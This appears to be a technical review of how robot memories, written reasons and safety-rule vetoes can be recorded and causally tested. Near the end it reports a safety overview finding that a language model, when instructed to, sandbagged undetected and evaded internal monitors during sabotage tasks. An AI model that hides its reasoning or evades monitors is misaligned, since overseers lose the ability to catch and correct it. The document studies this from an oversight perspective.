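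Each row stores the identifier of only the last event that supported it, not all 15. A separate entry for each run of the program gives the first and last events that run processed. To find the other 14, a reader has to pick out the attempts on glass cups within that range, then do the same for earlier runs, because the row's count accumulates across runs.

An action is harder to trace if the stored data has since been changed or deleted. The program overwrites a row when new events arrive, so by the time somebody investigates, the table may show a recommended force of 27 newtons when the robot used 25. The paper recommends recording which facts the robot consulted before an action, and it would be wise to copy their values as well. The software may also delete old events when storage fills up, which would leave a fact without the events it was based on.

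In this design, confidence in a fact doesn't fall with age, so a fact from last year carries as much weight as one from last week if both have the same count and the same variation in results. The hospital robot would still give full weight to six weeks of successful deliveries to Room 12 long after the laboratory had moved back.

All the tests in the paper use synthetic events, and the researchers say that no real fleet has yet produced a long enough history. One test used 1,000 generated grasps, 800 of them successful, and the program produced a single row with a success rate of 0.8. Running it again or shuffling the events did not change the result. This is good evidence that the counting works and is repeatable.

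In another test, a simulated planner skipped any grasp with a confidence below 0.5. It made about 80 per cent fewer failed attempts than a planner without memory, largely because it stopped trying to pick up unfamiliar objects. This benefit depended on the confidence values, because it disappeared when the researchers set them all to 1. A record therefore needs at least as good an explanation of the confidence value as of the force.

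During development, Abaza and colleagues' robots used a memory file with six associations and made 33 decisions from it in one session. The file still exists, and the logs show when the robots loaded it. But the team had compiled it from a wider history than the 17 logs it later published, so outsiders can read the associations but can't rebuild them from the published events.

### Memory that people can read

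A robot's memory can also be harder to trace when a model writes it. Some robots use a large model that keeps a note of its progress and rewrites it at every step. The version that led to an action may be gone one step later, and a mistake in one rewrite carries over into the next.

*LogLook* (Jiang, Tong and Bing, 2026) compares such a note with a log that the system keeps automatically. Each action adds one line to the log, with the command and the gripper's measurements just afterwards. The system also keeps all the model's earlier notes. In one simulated task, the robot had to place a cube on a target five times and then press a button. With only the rewritten note, the model lost count after the third placement and picked the cube up a sixth time, but with the log it counted correctly.

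Over 256 simulated episodes, the two kinds of memory had similar success rates because most failures came from motion planning. Excluding those, the robot failed 12 times with the note and 4 times with the log. At least 11 of the 12 failures with the note came from what the model had remembered or seen, compared with one of the 4 with the log. The numbers are small, but the log did better and is also easier to audit. It shows the width to which the gripper closed, but the model still has to judge whether the gripper was holding the right cube.

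Readable memory can also hold skills. In *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), a robot learns a new task from a few demonstrations while its models' weights stay fixed. The system turns the demonstrations into named skills. Each skill specifies what should change in the scene, when the skill applies, how to check the result and what to try if it fails. A second store holds text descriptions of past attempts, each with the outcome, a diagnosis, any repair that worked and links to the original observations.

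A person can read and correct these descriptions. If the robot keeps dropping a certain bowl, an engineer can find the skill for picking up bowls and read its conditions. The record of a failed attempt can include that skill's name.

The record makes only part of the decision readable. The robot's agent runs on GPT-6 Astra, a large OpenAI model, which chooses a skill and adapts it to the scene. The record can identify the skill and the past attempts that the model received, but it can't show how the model got from that text to its choice, because that step happens inside the model's weights.

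### Experience absorbed into the weights

A policy that learned entirely through training has no entry to look up. Suppose the hospital robot's arm learned to lift sample trays from 500 demonstrations by staff, and one day it tilts a tray. Some of those demonstrations may have taught it to tilt, but all 500 helped set the same weights, and the policy doesn't retrieve any of them when it acts.

*Data attribution* tries to link a trained robot's behaviour to individual training examples. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), it aims to estimate how a measure of that behaviour would change if one example had been missing from training. The direct method is to remove the example, train again and compare the results. Testing each of 500 demonstrations this way takes 500 extra training runs.

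An *influence function* estimates the answer without retraining. *TUCO* (2026), which uses the method to choose simulated demonstrations for training real robots, gives the standard formula:

influence = −(∇f)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ℓ is the policy's error on one training example, and ∇ℓ measures how that error changes as each weight changes. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the final weights, and its inverse converts ∇ℓ into a shift in the weights. ∇f measures how much that shift would change f, the behaviour being explained. Multiplying the result by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, estimates the effect on f of leaving the example out.

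For example, a policy might have a single weight, a grip force, which training sets to the average of five demonstrations. If the demonstrations use 20, 20, 20, 20 and 30 newtons, the weight is 22. If the error is half the squared difference between the weight and the demonstrated force, H is 1 and the influence of the last demonstration is 30 − 22 = 8. The estimated effect of removing it is −8/5, or −1.6 newtons. Retraining without it would give 20 newtons, a change of −2, so the estimate has the right direction and roughly the right size.

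Real policies are much harder to handle because a million weights give H a trillion entries, so practical methods have to approximate it. The formula also assumes a smooth error and a well-behaved H. If twenty members of staff all tilted the tray in the same way, removing any one demonstration would change very little, so each would get a low score even though together they taught the robot to tilt.

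*CUPID* (2025) explains that attribution is harder for robots because training rewards a policy for copying the demonstrator's action at each moment, while people judge the robot on whether the whole task succeeds, which depends on many actions in a row. During use, there is also no correct action to compare with the robot's. Most of this research, including *CUPID*, *DataMIL* (2025) and *ATHENA* (2026), uses attribution to select better training data. A ranking that is good enough for discarding poor demonstrations may not be good enough for explaining one accident.

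Some policies may work more like a memory than their design suggests. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) examines diffusion policies, which produce a sequence of movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It proposes that such a policy, when trained on few demonstrations, in effect finds the training image most similar to the current one and repeats the movements that went with it. Even when shown pictures of cats and dogs, the policy produced a movement sequence from its training data.

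The researchers then built a replacement that does the lookup explicitly. It finds the nearest training image, returns the stored movements and gives a warning if that image is too different. This makes decisions easy to record, because each match has an entry, a distance and any warning, much like the word matcher. The lookup idea remains a hypothesis about one family of policies, and it is less likely to hold for a policy with varied training that has to combine movements in new ways.

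*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) found a related pattern in vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into movements. When the researchers altered an instruction, the robot often carried out a task from its training instead of the one requested. A readout matched to the scene correctly identified that task in 34 of 45 cases, compared with 22 for the wording of the instruction.

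That is useful, but it identifies a familiar task rather than the demonstrations behind it, and it was wrong about a quarter of the time. The robot also wasn't simply replaying a recording, since in another test it chose the wrong object and still followed it when its position changed.

When a decision came straight from a learned policy, the record can give the versions of the weights and training data, but it can't accurately attribute the decision to one past experience. If an engineer later ranks the demonstrations by influence, the record should label the ranking as an estimate, include its method and date, and keep it separate from the evidence that the software logged when the robot acted. Otherwise, a reader could think a top-ranked tray demonstration is as certain a source as memory entry 417.

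## Testing whether the recorded memory or reason caused the action

The record entry "memory 417 retrieved, laboratory = Room 20" can be accurate, and the match score high, even if the hospital robot would have driven to Room 20 without that memory. The map may already label Room 20 as the laboratory, or training may have given the robot a habit of going there whenever it carries a tray.

*Retrieval* means the software fetched a memory and passed it on. *Causal use* means the robot would have acted differently if the content of that memory had been different. Establishing causal use requires changing the memory's content, keeping everything else the same and comparing the robot's actions.

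An engineer can run this test quickly on a robot that looks up destinations by fixed rules, but the result depends on what she changes. If she deletes entry 417, the robot may fall back on the map's label and still choose Room 20, which shows that it could choose that room without the memory. If she changes the entry to Room 12 and the robot then chooses Room 12, she knows that it follows the entry when it has one. After a wrong delivery, changing the entry is usually the more useful test because it shows what a mistaken entry would do.

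Learned policies are harder to test because their memory may be a bank of numbers, computed from earlier camera images, that can affect every movement. Almost any change to the bank will shift the arm a little, so a changed action is weak evidence that the robot used the memory to make a decision.

### How the Counterfactual Memory Audit works

Zhang and colleagues designed the *Counterfactual Memory Audit* for this problem. In one of their tasks, Put Back, a robot must lift a block from a tray and later return it to the same tray. When the robot has to choose, the candidate trays are all empty, so it can't tell from the camera image where the block came from and has to rely on memory.

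The audit has four steps:

1. The researchers run the task with two different pasts. In one the block comes from, say, the left tray, and in the other from the right. The robot's own software updates its memory in each run.
2. They bring both runs to the same present. The camera images, joint positions, instruction, recent commands, controller state and clocks must all be exactly equal. The researchers discard any pair that fails this check, and they do so before they see what the robot would do.
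3. They give the policy this present twice, once with each memory. The policy's weights stay fixed, and both queries use the same *random seed*, a number that fixes the policy's random draws, so chance cannot explain a difference between the two actions.
4. They save both actions and score each one against both pasts.

The scores are four increasingly strict tests. *Sensitivity*, S, is the average size of the difference between the two actions. It shows whether memory changed the movement, but two different movements can lead to the same tray.

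*Signed faithfulness*, F, measures whether the robot chose the tray that its memory called for. A decision scores +1 if the block moves clearly closer to the right tray, −1 if it moves clearly closer to the other, and 0 if the result is ambiguous. In Put Back, "clearly" means a lead of more than 5 per cent of the distance between the trays. The average score is p(correct) − p(wrong), and since the three rates add up to 1, this is the same as

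F = 2p(correct) + p(ambiguous) − 1

F is 1 if every choice is correct and 0 if correct and wrong choices are equally common. In Put Back, the researchers tested 64 pairs in both directions with three seeds, which makes 384 decisions. Their published rates correspond to 280 correct, 77 wrong and 27 ambiguous decisions, so F = 2 × 280/384 + 27/384 − 1 = 0.529.

*Physical value*, U, measures how much the matching memory helps the robot make progress. Suppose the block came from the left tray. The robot moves it 0.30 of the way to that tray with the matching memory and 0.10 of the way with the other memory, so the gain is 0.20. If the gain is also 0.20 when the block came from the right tray, U is 0.20.

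*Per-pair reliability* is the strictest measure. A pair counts as fully reliable only if the robot makes the correct choice with both memories under every seed. In Put Back, all six decisions must be correct.

### A changed action without a changed choice

Zhang and colleagues applied the audit to Mem-0, a policy that stores an early observation and a window of recent ones. They also audited a decision in a second task, Swap, in which the robot exchanges two identical blocks using three trays. This decision comes late in the task, after the robot has lifted a block and before it chooses an empty tray.

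| Measure | Put Back | Later Swap decision |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 20 ordinary runs | 20 | 19 |
| Pairs in which the action changed | 64 of 64 | 24 of 24 |
| Sensitivity, S | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Correct choices | 72.9% | 50% |
| Signed faithfulness, F | 0.529 | 0 |
| Physical value, U | 0.185 | −0.019 |
| Fully reliable pairs | 20 of 64 | 0 of 24 |

In the Swap decision, memory changed the path of the arm in every pair but never changed which tray the robot chose. That choice was correct for one of the two pasts, so half the decisions count as correct. Sensitivity was slightly higher than in Put Back, so a larger change in movement did not indicate better use of memory.

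The Put Back errors were also uneven. If each decision had an independent 72.9 per cent chance of being correct, all six would be correct in only about 10 of the 64 pairs. The actual number was 20, because the errors were concentrated on one tray. The robot chose correctly 11.5 per cent of the time when the block belonged on that tray, and between 86.5 and 97.9 per cent of the time for the other three. The researchers did not move the trays to find out why. It would be reasonable to claim that memory determined such a robot's choices for three of the trays, but not for the fourth.

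The route the arm took made very little difference to how often the robot chose correctly. The researchers tested this because the policy might have been responding to incidental differences between the two pasts, such as the route. They had the robot take either of two detours after lifting the block, and it chose correctly 75.3 per cent of the time after one and 75.7 per cent after the other.

Despite these figures, the results in ordinary runs were near-perfect. This may be partly because the robot makes a new decision after every short sequence of movements, so it can recover from a bad one. The audited situations may also be unusual. The researchers could not reproduce the exact Swap pairs in ordinary runs, and the audit does not estimate how often a robot faces a situation where the choice depends entirely on memory.

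### Planting a different history

The audit stops after one short sequence of movements. To see how memory affects the rest of a task, Zhang and colleagues interrupted simulated runs of Put Back and replaced the robot's history with one from a run that called for a different tray. They left the camera image and everything else unchanged. They did this with Mem-0 and a second policy, BridgeVLA++, and let each continue 48 times. All 48 continuations of each policy headed for the tray indicated by the substituted history, so none succeeded.

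When the researchers removed the robot's history and put the same one back, BridgeVLA++ succeeded in all 48 continuations and Mem-0 in 47, so the act of replacing the history does not explain the failures. The experiment is good evidence that the content of a memory can determine what a robot does, but it tested the history as a whole and doesn't identify which part mattered.

The result of such a test can depend on when the robot's movements are examined. In one group of Mem-0 runs, the researchers intervened early and examined the first movements that followed. None of these movements clearly favoured a tray, yet every run later committed to the tray in its history. An engineer who stopped the test after the first movements would have wrongly concluded that the memory had no effect.

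Memory also mattered in Swap, even though it did not determine the choice of tray in the audit. Zhang and colleagues wiped Mem-0's memory during Swap runs and later restored only the 4,096-byte early observation. The robot succeeded in 20 of 36 runs with the observation restored, 6 of 36 without it, and 26 of 36 when nobody interfered. A record that marked memory as "used" for the whole task would be correct, but it would mislead a reader who wanted to know why the robot chose a particular tray.

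### The audit on a physical robot

The researchers repeated the audit on a robot with two arms, after retraining parts of Mem-0 for it. They tested two tasks, each with eight pairs of histories and four runs per pair, for 32 runs per task. In Put Back, the robot selected the correct tray in six runs and the wrong one in six, and made no recognisable selection in 19. It completed the manipulation in nine runs, five of them at the wrong tray. In the other task, the robot had to pick up an object it had seen somebody lift, and it selected correctly in eight runs. No pair in either task was correct in all four runs.

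These figures show that the problem also occurs on physical robots, but they are too rough to show how common it is. The operators labelled the outcomes themselves, and nobody checked the labels blind. The robot also performed poorly, so many runs contained no choice to assess. Changing the random seed moved the joints about nine times as much as swapping the memory did. When the researchers repeated a run with the same opening movements, the robot did not reliably go in the same direction, even though the software reproduced the saved actions exactly. On physical hardware, a single repeat with a changed memory is therefore very weak evidence of whether the memory caused the action.

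### When a robot needs its history

Other audits suggest that a policy's use of memory depends on whether it needs the memory. *Present but Not Remembered* (Liao and Cao, 2026) examines policies that receive earlier camera images along with the current one. It focuses on Octo, a small policy that receives two images at a time.

The researchers first trained a simple program to reconstruct the earlier scene from Octo's internal values. It scored 0.389 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they removed everything the current image already revealed, the score fell to 0.019. So Octo's internal values contained information about the past, but nearly all of it was also in the current image.

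The researchers then replaced the internal values for the earlier image with values from another recording and measured how far the action shifted. Octo relied significantly more on its history when they blacked out the current image completely, but not when they covered part of it or blurred it. Another policy, CronusVLA, used its history routinely and relied on it less when the current image went black. Planting a history also moved CronusVLA's actions towards those that fit that history, but had little useful effect on Octo.

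These results are consistent with those of Zhang and colleagues, who chose moments when the current image could not supply the answer. Such moments were rare in Liao and Cao's data, where an automatic search found at most 3 natural cases among 250 pairs of images. A robot could therefore act without using its history for months, then depend on it when something covers its camera. Liao and Cao calculated actions but did not have a robot carry them out. They also tested only for information about the previous image, so Octo might still store something more abstract, such as its progress through a task.

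A useful test has to remove the part of the history that the action supposedly depends on. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) includes a task in which a robot must count how many times it has picked up an object. Hiding a stretch of video without a pick-up left the count unchanged, but the policy failed when the hidden frames contained evidence it needed. Hiding an irrelevant stretch of similar length is a good control because it shows whether the policy reacts to missing frames in general.

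A robot's visual history can also cause mistakes. *MOON* (2026) restarted four navigation policies from the same simulated positions, with and without their visual history. Compared with clearing the history, keeping all of it raised the success rate by 27.7 percentage points while the robot was on its route, but lowered the rate after the robot had strayed. A record of a wrong turn should therefore include the history the robot had at the time.

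### Written reasons and what they can prove

Some robots also record a reason in words, such as the short reasons the VLM gives in Abaza and colleagues' system. For the hospital robot, the VLM might answer "Room 12, because the corridor to Room 20 is closed". A language model can write a sensible reason for a choice it made on other grounds, so the recorded reason may not be the cause of the decision.

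One immediate check is whether the reason comes before or after the room number in the model's output. These models produce text piece by piece, and each piece can depend only on what came before it, so a reason printed after the number cannot have influenced it. A reason printed before the number may have influenced it, but somebody still has to test whether it did. The record should therefore keep the model's output in its original order.

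*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *functional* reasoning, which improves a robot's performance, from *faithful* reasoning, which reflects how the robot chose its action. The paper argues that a faithful reason must agree with the scene and the action, but that agreement doesn't prove faithfulness, because the model might compute its action in another way and produce text that happens to fit.

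They also compared two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that writes a reason before it plans a path. One version had extra training by trial and error. An annotator judged the reasons from both versions in 200 scenes. The extra training often improved the planned path even where the reason stayed the same or got worse, so better driving was not good evidence of better reasons.

### Changing the reason and watching the vehicle

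Researchers can test a written reason much as they test a memory. They keep the scene fixed, replace the text and see whether the action changes to match. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the models Alpamayo and ORION in a driving simulator.

ORION's text influenced its movement, but the meaning of the text did not explain the influence. The model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its planned movement in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the situation. The researchers then took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. It shortened the planned path at 81.9 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.437 metres across all steps. The same words shuffled into nonsense shortened the path at 81.4 per cent of steps, by an average of 0.429 metres. Repeating the single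 word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original text.

Alpamayo 1.5, the version with extra training, drove in line with its own text less often, partly because it still wrote that the car should slow down after the car had slowed to a crawl. But when the road was empty and the researchers inserted a reason that mentioned a car ahead, the vehicle covered 20.1 metres less than normal in 5.9 seconds.

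They also placed obstacles in the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a stationary car that filled the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped in every trial. The simulator looked different from the real roads in Alpamayo's training, which probably made the model rely on text more than usual.

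In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) used recorded drives and a stricter control. They measured how far the planned path shifted when they reworded each reason without changing its meaning, then subtracted this from the shift when they changed the meaning, to exclude sensitivity to wording alone.

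With this control, changing the decision in the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, about 19 per cent of the shift caused by blanking its cameras. A third model, AutoVLA, was affected more by the presence of text than by its meaning. Deleting the reason moved its path by 0.45 metres in one set of drives, while pasting in the decision from another scene moved it by only 0.01 metres.

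Yet AutoVLA's reasons usually matched its movements. When the reason included a move to the left or right, the planned path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes, compared with 71 of 155 for Alpamayo 1.5. Some of Alpamayo's mismatches may not be real contradictions, because its text often describes a small nudge within a lane, and a car that nudges left on a road bending right can still end up further to the right. Even so, a hospital that checked only whether reasons matched movements would prefer AutoVLA, although changing the meaning of its reasons had less effect.

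The researchers also erased from the camera images objects that the models had given as reasons, such as a stopped truck. The new reasons no longer mentioned the erased objects, but the new paths did not always follow the new reasons. A written reason can therefore describe accurately what the cameras show but explain poorly why the vehicle moved.

### One robot model with two different results

Results from robot arms depend just as much on the situation. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, built a monitor that predicts when a model's stated reason is going wrong and steers the wording towards a correct reason. With Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct reasons rose from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. In 300 difficult simulated drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent.

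They tried the same method on DeepThinkVLA, a model that writes a reason before each short sequence of arm movements. The share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but the success rate barely changed, falling from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent.

Before any correction, most of DeepThinkVLA's reasons mentioned an intention to grasp or release something. After these reasons, the gripper's fingers moved in the stated direction 9.0 per cent of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9 per cent of the time. The remaining cases, in which the fingers moved by no more than 2 millimetres, are hard to interpret because an arm still approaching a cup should not close its gripper yet. The opposite movements are more troubling because they outnumber the matching ones.

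Karnik and colleagues also replaced the reasons altogether in 100 simulated episodes. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86 per cent of them with its own reasons, 89 per cent with correct reasons, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no reasons. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The replacements still changed about a fifth to a quarter of the gripper commands, so the text affected the movement without guiding it, as memory did in the Swap decision.

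Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, got a very different result with the same model. They used ten tasks in one scene, so the camera image did not reveal which task the robot should do. They then corrupted the instruction, for example by changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". When they inserted the reason the model would have written for the original instruction, the success rate was 47.8 percentage points higher than when the model reasoned from the corrupted one, but still 38.0 points lower than with the correct instruction.

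The two findings are probably compatible. Karnik and colleagues left the instruction intact, so the model could get the goal from it and had little need for the written reason. In the other experiment, only the inserted reason still named the right goal. "This model follows its reasons" is therefore too broad a claim for a record. A test result should specify the model version, the kind of task and the other information available to the model.

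### Evidence from language models

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in models that only produce text. In one common test, they add a hint to a question, see whether the hint changes the answer, and check whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 1 to 20 per cent of cases. It also cites an evaluation by Young (2026) of 12 models with public weights, whose faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Training methods predicted the scores better than model size did.

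*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links the causal role of written reasoning to task difficulty. A model that can answer an easy question directly may write out its reasoning without depending on it.

A newer model can be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) reports that the model is less *monitorable* than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

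OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and it considers Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. The statement still matters for robot records because some robots, such as the one in *Teach and Grow*, already use Astra.

Future models may also write less of their reasoning in readable text. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts worry that other companies will extend a design used in Astra until people can't read any of a model's reasoning steps. A robot's record could still include a short reason, but nobody could compare it with the longer reasoning behind it.

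### What carries over to robots

The same tests can be applied to robots, since a robot's VLM can leave an influence out of its reason just as a chatbot can. The percentages from chatbots can't be assumed to hold for robots, because a model that conceals a hint in a quiz might not conceal the influence of a misleading sign on a hospital door. The driving experiments don't settle this. Manalu and colleagues, for example, removed objects that the reasons mentioned, so their test could not reveal an influence that the reasons omitted. OpenAI's overview describes no monitorability tests on robots.

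The tests of written reasons described here also used simulators or recorded drives. Zhang and colleagues used a physical robot but tested its memory, not its reasons. It is therefore unclear how much a corrected or mistaken reason would change a real delivery robot's behaviour.

Robots have one advantage over chatbots: software can check their stated reasons against sensor readings in every decision cycle. If the reason is "I am holding the tray", the width of the gripper can show that it is empty. If the reason is "slowing down for a patient", the wheel speeds can show whether the robot slowed down. A mismatch is worth an alert, but a match doesn't prove that the reason caused the movement.

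Engineers can run the slower causal tests on important decisions. For example, the VLM may have sent the samples to Room 12 and written that the corridor to Room 20 was closed. An engineer can remove the closure from a copy of the saved map and ask the same model version the same question several times. If the model still chooses Room 12, the closed corridor was probably not the reason.

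## Recording a rule veto

If the closed-corridor rule blocks the hospital robot's trip to Room 20, an engineer can usually confirm this by running the same version of the rule on the saved map and checking whether it blocks the trip again. She doesn't need the experiments that memories and written reasons require. To allow this check, the record has to contain the rule's version, the values the rule used and the action that another component had proposed.

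### Where a rule can step in

The evidence worth saving from a veto depends on what the rule checks and when. A rule can check the instruction before any component has chosen a destination, check the plan before the robot sets off, or filter each motion command while the robot drives.

| Field | Check on the instruction | Check on the plan | Filter on the motion command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The nurse wrote "not Room 12" | The corridor to Room 20 is closed | A patient is close ahead |
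| Proposed action | Often none yet | Drive to Room 20 | Drive forward at 1.00 m/s |
| Measured values | The matching words and the places they exclude | The mark on the map, its date and its source | The distance, the sensor and the reading's age |
| Replacement action | Send the instruction to the VLM with a list of forbidden places | Another room, a slower trip, a refusal or a request for help | The closest permitted speed |
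| What followed | The destination finally chosen | Whether the robot stayed out of the corridor | Speed and distance afterwards |

Checks on the instruction are the hardest to record fully. If a nurse types "Take the samples to the laboratory, but not Room 12", the software may skip its stored associations. The record can then show that the word "not" triggered the rule, but not which room the memory would have supplied. The software could still run the skipped memory lookup and save the result without acting on it. An engineer could then see whether the rule had prevented a mistake or interrupted a correct choice.

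*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes four possible results for a check on a robot's plan: allow, modify, deny and escalate. In its example, a robot has to fetch an object from a workspace it shares with people, and the rules let it grasp the object only with less force and at a lower speed. A reader of the record is most likely to miss a "modify" result, because a gentler grasp looks like an ordinary one unless the record contains both the original and the modified version. A blocked trip is easier to notice because it leaves the robot standing still.

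The rule software can also crash, in which case the design by Qin and colleagues halts the robot. So the record needs to show whether a rule ordered the halt or it happened because no rule could run.

This kind of check needs a plan made of separate steps, such as "drive" and "grasp". Some learned policies turn camera images directly into continuous movement without producing such steps. Qin and colleagues note that rules for these policies would have to limit the movement itself.

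### The smallest permitted change

A motion filter usually changes the proposed command as little as possible. *FAITH* (2026), which concerns filters for systems that learn by trial and error, gives the standard formula:

a* = argmin ‖a − p‖², subject to B(s, a) ≤ 0

Here p is the command the policy proposed and s is the current situation. The function B is zero or negative for every permitted command. The filter picks the permitted command a with the smallest squared distance from p. If p is itself permitted, that distance is zero and the filter passes p on unchanged.

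B often comes from a *control barrier function*, h, which measures the remaining safety margin. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the usual condition:

ḣ ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the margin's rate of change. The function α sets how fast the margin may shrink, allowing it to shrink faster when it is large.

Suppose a patient steps out of a doorway 1.70 metres ahead of the hospital robot and stands still. The robot must stay at least 0.50 metres away, so h = 1.70 − 0.50 = 1.20 metres. Driving straight at the patient at speed v shrinks the margin at the same speed, so ḣ = −v. If the hospital sets α(h) = 0.5h, the condition becomes

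v ≤ 0.5 × 1.20 = 0.60 m/s

The policy proposes 1.00 m/s. The closest permitted speed is 0.60 m/s, and the entry might look like this:

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Cycle and time | No. 4125, 14 May, 11:06:31 |
| Proposed action | Forward at 1.00 m/s, from learned policy 8 |
| Rule and version | Patient distance, rules 12: v ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 0.50) |
| Measured values | Distance 1.70 m, laser scanner, reading 20 ms old |
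| Result | Modified; limit 0.60 m/s |
| Replacement action | Forward at 0.60 m/s |
| What followed | After 4 s: distance 0.66 m, speed 0.08 m/s |

The last row shows a problem that the others do not. The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer to the patient, so the robot creeps towards her and never drives around her. *FAITH* explains that the smallest change at each moment is not necessarily the best one for the task. Every entry from this encounter could show the rule working correctly even though the samples arrived late.

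If the patient walks towards the robot at 0.80 m/s, the margin shrinks at v + 0.80, so the condition requires v ≤ −0.20 m/s, which means the robot must reverse. If another rule forbids reversing, no command is permitted, and the formula does not identify the least harmful of the forbidden ones. Other software then has to take over, perhaps by braking, and the record should name that software. Otherwise a reader might attribute the stop to the filter.

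Some filters avoid this dead end by treating the limit as slightly flexible. They add a *slack*, an amount by which the command may break the rule, and penalise its square. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that whenever the rule has to act, some slack generally remains, however heavy the penalty. With the patient standing still and a penalty weight of 99, the filter would minimise

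(v − 1.00)² + 99 × slack², with v ≤ 0.60 + slack

The best slack is 0.40/(1 + 99) = 0.004, so the robot drives at 0.604 m/s. A record with a limit of 0.600 and a command of 0.604 would appear to show a fault unless it also listed the slack.

The example assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. A real rule has to allow for braking, and the function that computes its margin may be trained. If so, the record needs the version of the function's weights as well as "rules 12".

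A filter may run dozens or hundreds of times a second, so a full entry each time would make the useful ones hard to find. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible situations into regions so that the software can use a ready-made formula until the robot enters a new region. A recorder could similarly write an entry when a rule starts to change commands, when a different rule takes over and when the changes stop. It could also record the shortest distance and the largest correction in between.

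### What the proposed action reveals

At 1.70 metres from the patient, the filter turns proposals of 0.65, 1.00 and 1.20 m/s into the same command of 0.60 m/s. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. During training by trial and error, all three proposals earn the same reward, so the reward alone does not teach the policy to favour 0.65 over 1.20. One remedy is to add a penalty that grows with the difference between the proposed and permitted actions. The training program needs both actions to calculate this penalty.

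A person who reads a record without proposed actions can also miss a change in the policy. Suppose the hospital robot's policy proposed 0.65 m/s near patients in January and, after more training, proposes 1.20 m/s in June. The final command is 0.60 m/s in both months, so the record shows no change. If the laser scanner then fails to detect a patient in a wheelchair, the rule will not limit the speed, and the robot will drive at 1.20 m/s.

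A policy that has learned to slow down by itself would leave exactly the same final commands as a reckless policy that a good rule filter slows down. The hospital can tell them apart only if the log also records the actions the policy proposed.

### A guard that never had to block

Abaza and colleagues' robots have a two-stage guard against going where the user has told them not to go. The software first searches the instruction for words such as "not" and, if it finds one, sends the instruction straight to the VLM. It also removes the negative words and searches the rest of the instruction for the places the user probably meant to exclude. The VLM receives a list of these forbidden places with its prompt.

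The second stage examines the VLM's answer. It stops the robot from driving if the answer names a forbidden place, contains no usable place, or cannot be checked against the list.

In the physical trials, the first stage fired 39 times, in response to 14 distinct instructions that the researchers repeated. The system also settled 39 decisions from memory, but the equal counts are a coincidence. The guard skips memory whenever it fires, so no decision belongs to both groups.

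| Result after the guard fired | Times |
|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 22 |
| Permitted destination | 13 |
| Error, with no usable result | 4 |

The robots never drove to a forbidden destination. In 26 of the 39 cases, the system had not selected a destination, and in the other 13, the VLM had already chosen a permitted one, so the second stage had nothing to block. As Abaza and colleagues acknowledge, the campaign did not show whether that stage could have stopped a forbidden choice.

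It also gives only a rough idea of how often the VLM would name a forbidden place. Even if all 14 instructions had produced a proposal and were typical of everyday use, a model that named a forbidden place for almost one instruction in five would still have a 5 per cent chance of naming none across all 14. The repetitions add little, because they test the same sentences again.

The researchers later replayed 13 of these decisions through three models, three times each. None of the 117 answers named a forbidden place. However, the replays left out the cycles in which the original model had failed, which were probably the harder ones.

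The researchers tested the second stage directly by feeding the software invented VLM answers. These included 27 forbidden place numbers across the 14 instructions. The software rejected all 27, marked each as a violation and issued no command to drive. It also accepted all 14 permitted places supplied for comparison.

The researchers had already used the same cases for debugging, so this test confirms that the code does what they expected, but not that the list of forbidden places is right. If the software misparsed "anywhere except the lift" and left the lift off the list, the second stage would approve the lift. Each approval record should therefore include the list.

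### Blocking before and during an action

Qin and colleagues tested their rules on a much larger number of forbidden actions, but only in simulation. They ran 1,000 trials with a robot arm on a mobile base and gave the robot an unauthorised action in about half of them, such as entering a forbidden zone or using a skill without permission. The rules blocked 490 unauthorised actions, missed 17 and allowed all 493 legitimate ones. The reported interception rate of 96.2 per cent is an average over five groups of trials, while the pooled counts give 96.6 per cent.

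The absence of false rejections is limited evidence of how real robots would perform, because the simulation clearly separated authorised from unauthorised actions. The researchers expect real robots to block some legitimate actions.

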